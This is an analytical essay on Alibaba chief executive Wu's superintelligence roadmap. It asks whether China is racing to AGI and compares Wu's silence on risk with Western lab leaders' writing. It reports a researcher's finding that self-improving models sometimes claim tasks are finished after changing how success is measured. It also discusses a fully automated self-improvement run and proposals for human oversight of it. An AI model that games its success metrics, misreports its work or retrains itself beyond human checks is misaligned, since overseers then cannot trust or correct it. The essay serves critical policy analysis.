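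Lin was estimating who would lead, not when AGI would arrive, and a person can expect AGI soon while expecting Americans to build it. His remarks about chips bear more directly on Wu's priorities. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that American labs might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and that they invested a huge amount of it in next-generation research. He said "just fulfilling delivery requirements" took up the vast majority of his own side's computing power.

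Alibaba put customers first when chips were short, which fits Sheehan's description of a company selling cloud services. This shows how little capacity the existing business left for pursuing superintelligence, but it does not prove that Wu was insincere, because those customers also help pay for the research.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Even if Wu was sincere, he was speaking for one company, and his statements would not show that China is racing to build AGI. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that it is not. The essay did not discuss Wu. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent or that current methods would be enough to reach it. They added that the country's top leaders had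 not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a vast state project to build it. They saw a race between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. Selina Xu, a technology policy researcher, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had also contrasted Silicon Valley's preoccupation with AGI with China's emphasis on using existing AI.

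The government's AI+ plan of August 2025 supports this view. Sheehan, whom Afra quoted, noted that the plan "doesn't cite AGI as the driver" of the changes it describes and pays relatively little attention to frontier AI. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) reports that Professor Gong Ke said at Davos in January 2026 that the plan emphasises diffusion and adoption over AGI and calls for AI agents to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

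Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, although some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talked about trying to achieve it (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He thought China was competing in several other areas: efficient models, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. He also contrasted Alibaba's three-year spending plan with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Alibaba's spending has since risen to the equivalent of about $35 billion a year, about a fifth of the average for those four companies.

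Chan's distinction also reconciles Toner's view with that of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, as Toner said, without a national programme to reach it first. The companies are not entirely separate from the state, since a state fund has invested 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek, but that was only about 2 per cent of the funding round.

A policy of adopting AI could still lead towards superintelligence if Wu's theory is right, because the AI+ plan promotes much the same agents and devices that he relies on for data. Adoption matters less under Liang's theory, in which the decisive advances would come from research on learning.

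Writing about the 2025 Apsara Conference, the research firm Forrester judged ASI "still too far away" and AGI "not close either", and advised businesses to concentrate on the cloud services Alibaba already offered. Its judgment about AGI has held up poorly, as has Tsai's twenty-year estimate. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

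Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. Liang reportedly told investors that models had surpassed the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming but still could not replace an employee, because they did not learn on the job. ASI in Wu's sense has not arrived, although AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' research under human supervision, which is a partial form of self-iteration. Most of these advances came from American companies, so they support Wu's prediction about AI's direction more than his hopes for Alibaba's part in it.

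## What the roadmap said about risk, compared with Western lab leaders

In his speech of 24 September 2025, Wu said almost nothing about what could go wrong with superintelligence. The full English transcript from Geopolitechs contains no mention of safety, misuse, loss of control or regulation.

A few passages come close to discussing risk. Wu said that accessing models over the internet, the usual method today, does not protect privacy well enough. He listed this as a product fault, alongside slow responses and poor memory, and his remedy was to run models on every kind of device. He also said that future models would "correct biases" as they learned, which would leave a biased model to correct itself. People set the goals in the second stage of the roadmap, but Wu did not say who would set them in the third.

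Wu's closing question about how people and superintelligence would live together got only an optimistic answer, and Afra's condensed version leaves the question out.

On jobs, Wu argued that every technological revolution that raised productivity had also created "entirely new demands". 李's report for Huanqiu paraphrases him as saying that AI would not replace people, which is hard to reconcile with his remark to investors in February that AGI might replace half of the world's output. The historical argument also has a gap, because new demands created jobs in the past when machines could not do most of the new work, and a system that surpasses people could do it.

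### Who checks a model that retrains itself

The lack of safeguards in Wu's roadmap matters most for the third stage, self-iteration. When people train a model, they choose the data, test the result and decide whether to release it. These steps do not guarantee a safe model, but people can stop at each one. In Wu's third stage, the model takes over this work and keeps changing while in use, so a safety test would cover only the version tested. Wu did not name any test that a new version would have to pass, any change that would need a person's approval or any point at which Alibaba would halt the process.

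A model that evaluates its own progress can make mistakes. Ma Xingjun, who studies self-improving AI at Fudan University, told The Paper in September 2026 that models sometimes reported a task as finished after changing how success was measured. Ma said that once the code and reports grow too long for people to review, people can only ask the AI about them and cannot be sure its answer is right. If such a model also selects the training data for its successor, the successor may have the same fault.

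In a November 2026 column for the Chinese site DoNews, Xia Qi described a similar problem with AI memory. A model that succeeds once by luck may record the method as a general rule and build on it. Xia wanted an outside check before such a record takes effect.

The Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, published a more detailed proposal in July 2026 that sorts self-improving AI into five levels. Tools that only help researchers would need no extra limits. Systems that form their own hypotheses and modify their own structure would have restricted resources and compulsory outside tests. The highest level, full self-improvement, would in principle be off limits without supervision. The proposal also separates evaluation from the system being improved and requires human approval for every major change.

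Such controls would take time, and a company that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals. The proposal came ten months after Wu's speech, so he could not have addressed it there. But the problem was already well known. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described machines designing ever better machines, and added that the first of them would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

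### What Western leaders wrote about superintelligence

NBC News suggested that Wu's speech could have come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, or Elon Musk of xAI. It described such Californian optimists as selling a utopia while largely avoiding the question of how humanity would survive it. Several Western lab leaders have set out their views at length, so this description can be checked.

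OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published *Personal Superintelligence* that July. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. Amodei wrote mainly about benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and about dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

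| Text | Benefits promised | Risks named | Safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, September 2025 | Advances in medicine, materials, energy and space travel; less routine work | Weak privacy in current services | None |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | A far more prosperous future | A threat to human existence | Coordination between labs, perhaps with a limit on the pace of progress; an international inspection agency |
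| Altman, June 2025 | Faster science; cheap, abundant intelligence and energy | AI that does not serve people's long-term wishes; concentrated power; the loss of whole classes of jobs | Solve alignment (making AI act as people intend), then spread access widely |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | A personal assistant that helps people pursue their own goals | Unspecified "novel safety concerns"; central control of automated work | Rigour about risks; care over which models to release openly |
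| Suleyman, November 2025 | Better medical diagnosis, clean energy and AI companions | Losing control of a system designed to keep getting smarter | Limits on autonomy; systems built for particular problems |
| Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Decades of progress in biology within a few years | AI acting against people; biological weapons; seizure of power; job losses | Training in values; research into how models work inside; transparency laws; controls on chip exports |

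NBC's comparison fits the hopeful part of Amodei's writing. Wu's "super scientists" would fit into Amodei's 2024 essay. But Amodei explained in that essay why he was setting the dangers aside, and in May 2025 he warned publicly that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Either man might have listed the same benefits as Wu, but probably would not have given a full account of superintelligence without naming any danger, as Wu did.

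Zuckerberg is a closer match to Wu. His essay also mentions safety only briefly and describes no particular accident or misuse. But he said Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, whereas Wu presented the free release of Qwen purely as a way to spread it.

The comparison is a little unfair to Wu, since a keynote to cloud customers differs from a personal essay, and American executives also leave extinction out of their product launches. One speech doesn't show that he had no worries. Still, he chose to devote this keynote to superintelligence and spent time on interstellar travel, so he had room to discuss risk.

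Naming a risk is also not the same as reducing it. Musk founded xAI the same year he signed the call for a pause. Two months after its 2023 statement, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team within a year.

Warnings about AI can also serve a company's interests. 虎嗅网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026) argues that expensive safety reviews keep competitors out because only the leading labs can afford them. It adds that these labs present stronger AI as the defence against dangerous AI, so every warning becomes a reason to build more. But warnings that are good for business can still be sincere, and so can Wu's optimism.

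A public warning does give outsiders a standard to apply. Critics could accuse OpenAI of abandoning its promise because it had made one, but Wu made no promise that they could hold Alibaba to.

### How people concerned with AI risk responded

Risk played a small part in the published reaction. NBC News quoted four specialists on the speech and on China's interest in AGI, and none of their quoted remarks dealt with safety. They included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who has long worked on AI policy and safety, but her quoted comments were about whether China was pursuing AGI at all. The sentence comparing Wu with Amodei and Musk was the reporter's own.

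As a partial explanation for the lack of a Chinese debate, Afra suggested that China has no equivalent of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In Afra's view, no public figure in China combines technical knowledge with moral warnings in that way. Afra's point is about fame, and Chinese scientists have spoken about the risk, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

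On 22 October 2025, four weeks after Wu's speech, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The ban would have prohibited the goal Wu had announced, though the statement names no company and is not a reply to him.

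Some Chinese scholars criticised the industry's talk of superintelligence as new sales language or entertainment. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, summarised that criticism in a 2026 paper and thought the critics missed the deeper question of what such a system would mean for human existence. The paper's abstract discusses the industry in general and does not mention Alibaba.

### Alibaba's safety practice

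Wu's speech did not mention safeguards, but Alibaba had adopted some. In December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments drawn up by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The signatories promised to test their models for dangers, maintain safety teams and disclose more about their systems. In September 2025, the month of Wu's speech, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a free model that classifies requests and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe so that developers can block the worst. This kind of filter helps against everyday misuse but does little about the risks of a model that changes its own training.

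Alibaba Cloud received a D-minus in the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the lowest grade among eight companies. No company scored above a C-plus. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, so a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as bad practice. Outsiders have a hard time telling the two apart, which is a reason to want more disclosure from a company that aims to build superintelligence.

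Releasing models freely makes safety both easier and harder to manage. By September 2026 Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models, which people had downloaded over 3 billion times and turned into more than 300,000 derivatives, according to *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026). Outside researchers can examine an open model directly, whereas most leading American models are closed to them. But anyone can retrain a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses requests, and Alibaba cannot take the copy back.

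### The keynote of September 2026

Wu returned to the Apsara Conference on 22 September 2026 with a larger forecast. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026), he said machines did less than 3 per cent as much thinking as people but would eventually do 1,000 times as much. He also expected machines to handle 99.9 per cent of cognitive work, which is the same forecast, since 1,000 parts in 1,001 is 99.9 per cent. In 2025 he had spoken of freeing people from 80 per cent of routine work.

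He now named recursive self-improvement as the route to superintelligence. 李's 2026 report describes a cycle in which the model finds its own weaknesses from real feedback, designs experiments, prepares data and evaluates the results. The Economic Observer wanted to keep that last step separate.

Alibaba said it had already run such a cycle. According to 李, Qwen3.8-Max worked for over a month with "zero" human participation and completed 33 rounds of improvement. It built the training process and the data, designed the experiments and found faults. The company's press release, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), calls the runs "fully automated" and reports that the model's score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45.

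Both accounts attribute the five points to self-improvement combined with other training techniques, so the share due to self-improvement alone is unknown. Two further experiments had clearer results. The model adapted software to a T-Head chip it had never encountered, raising the throughput of each running copy of another Qwen model by 96 per cent. It also spent more than 60 hours redesigning part of a chip, using design tools over 10,000 times, and reduced the area by 42 per cent.

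Chip area and processing speed are easy to measure, which makes them good targets for an automated cycle. Safety is much harder to score. Suppose, for illustration, that each round had a 1 per cent chance of adding an unnoticed fault. After 33 rounds, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 28 per cent, and the capability score could still rise. The published accounts of the experiment include no safety result to compare with the 45.

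The experiment also fits poorly with the 2025 roadmap's reliance on physical data, because Qwen3.8-Max made its gains with code, training data and design software. Wu could reply that 33 rounds are still far from superintelligence and that physical data will matter later, but the first steps evidently did not require it.

Two days before the keynote, Qu Ao, a former member of ByteDance's Seed research team, said in 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026) that only "partial loops" of self-improvement worked so far across the field. Alibaba's result fits that description because the model ran the rounds alone, but people had built it, given it the project and decided what to do with the result.

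Wu's enthusiasm was conspicuous because Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for slower progress at the frontier, and technology shares had fallen in response. Alibaba presented the absence of people as an achievement, while Amodei wrote that month that unrestrained self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. On the day of Wu's keynote, according to The Paper, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement had not yet happened and warned that "we should not pursue it" unless it could be done safely.

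Neither Yicai Global nor 李 reports that Wu's keynote mentioned danger, limits or the American calls for a slowdown, though news reports can leave out a passing remark. Wu did say that AI should align with human culture, taste and values. In 李's account, he said this while discussing models that understand voices, images and facial expressions, so he seems to have meant that products should be pleasant and useful. Zuckerberg argued that September that labs that neglected alignment would fall behind, a commercial case that would have suited a cloud company better.

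Wu closed by saying, "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become." He had ended in much the same way a year earlier, according to 21CTO's *Charting the Path to Superintelligent AI*. The claim holds as long as people direct the machines, but he did not explain in either year how people would keep directing them.
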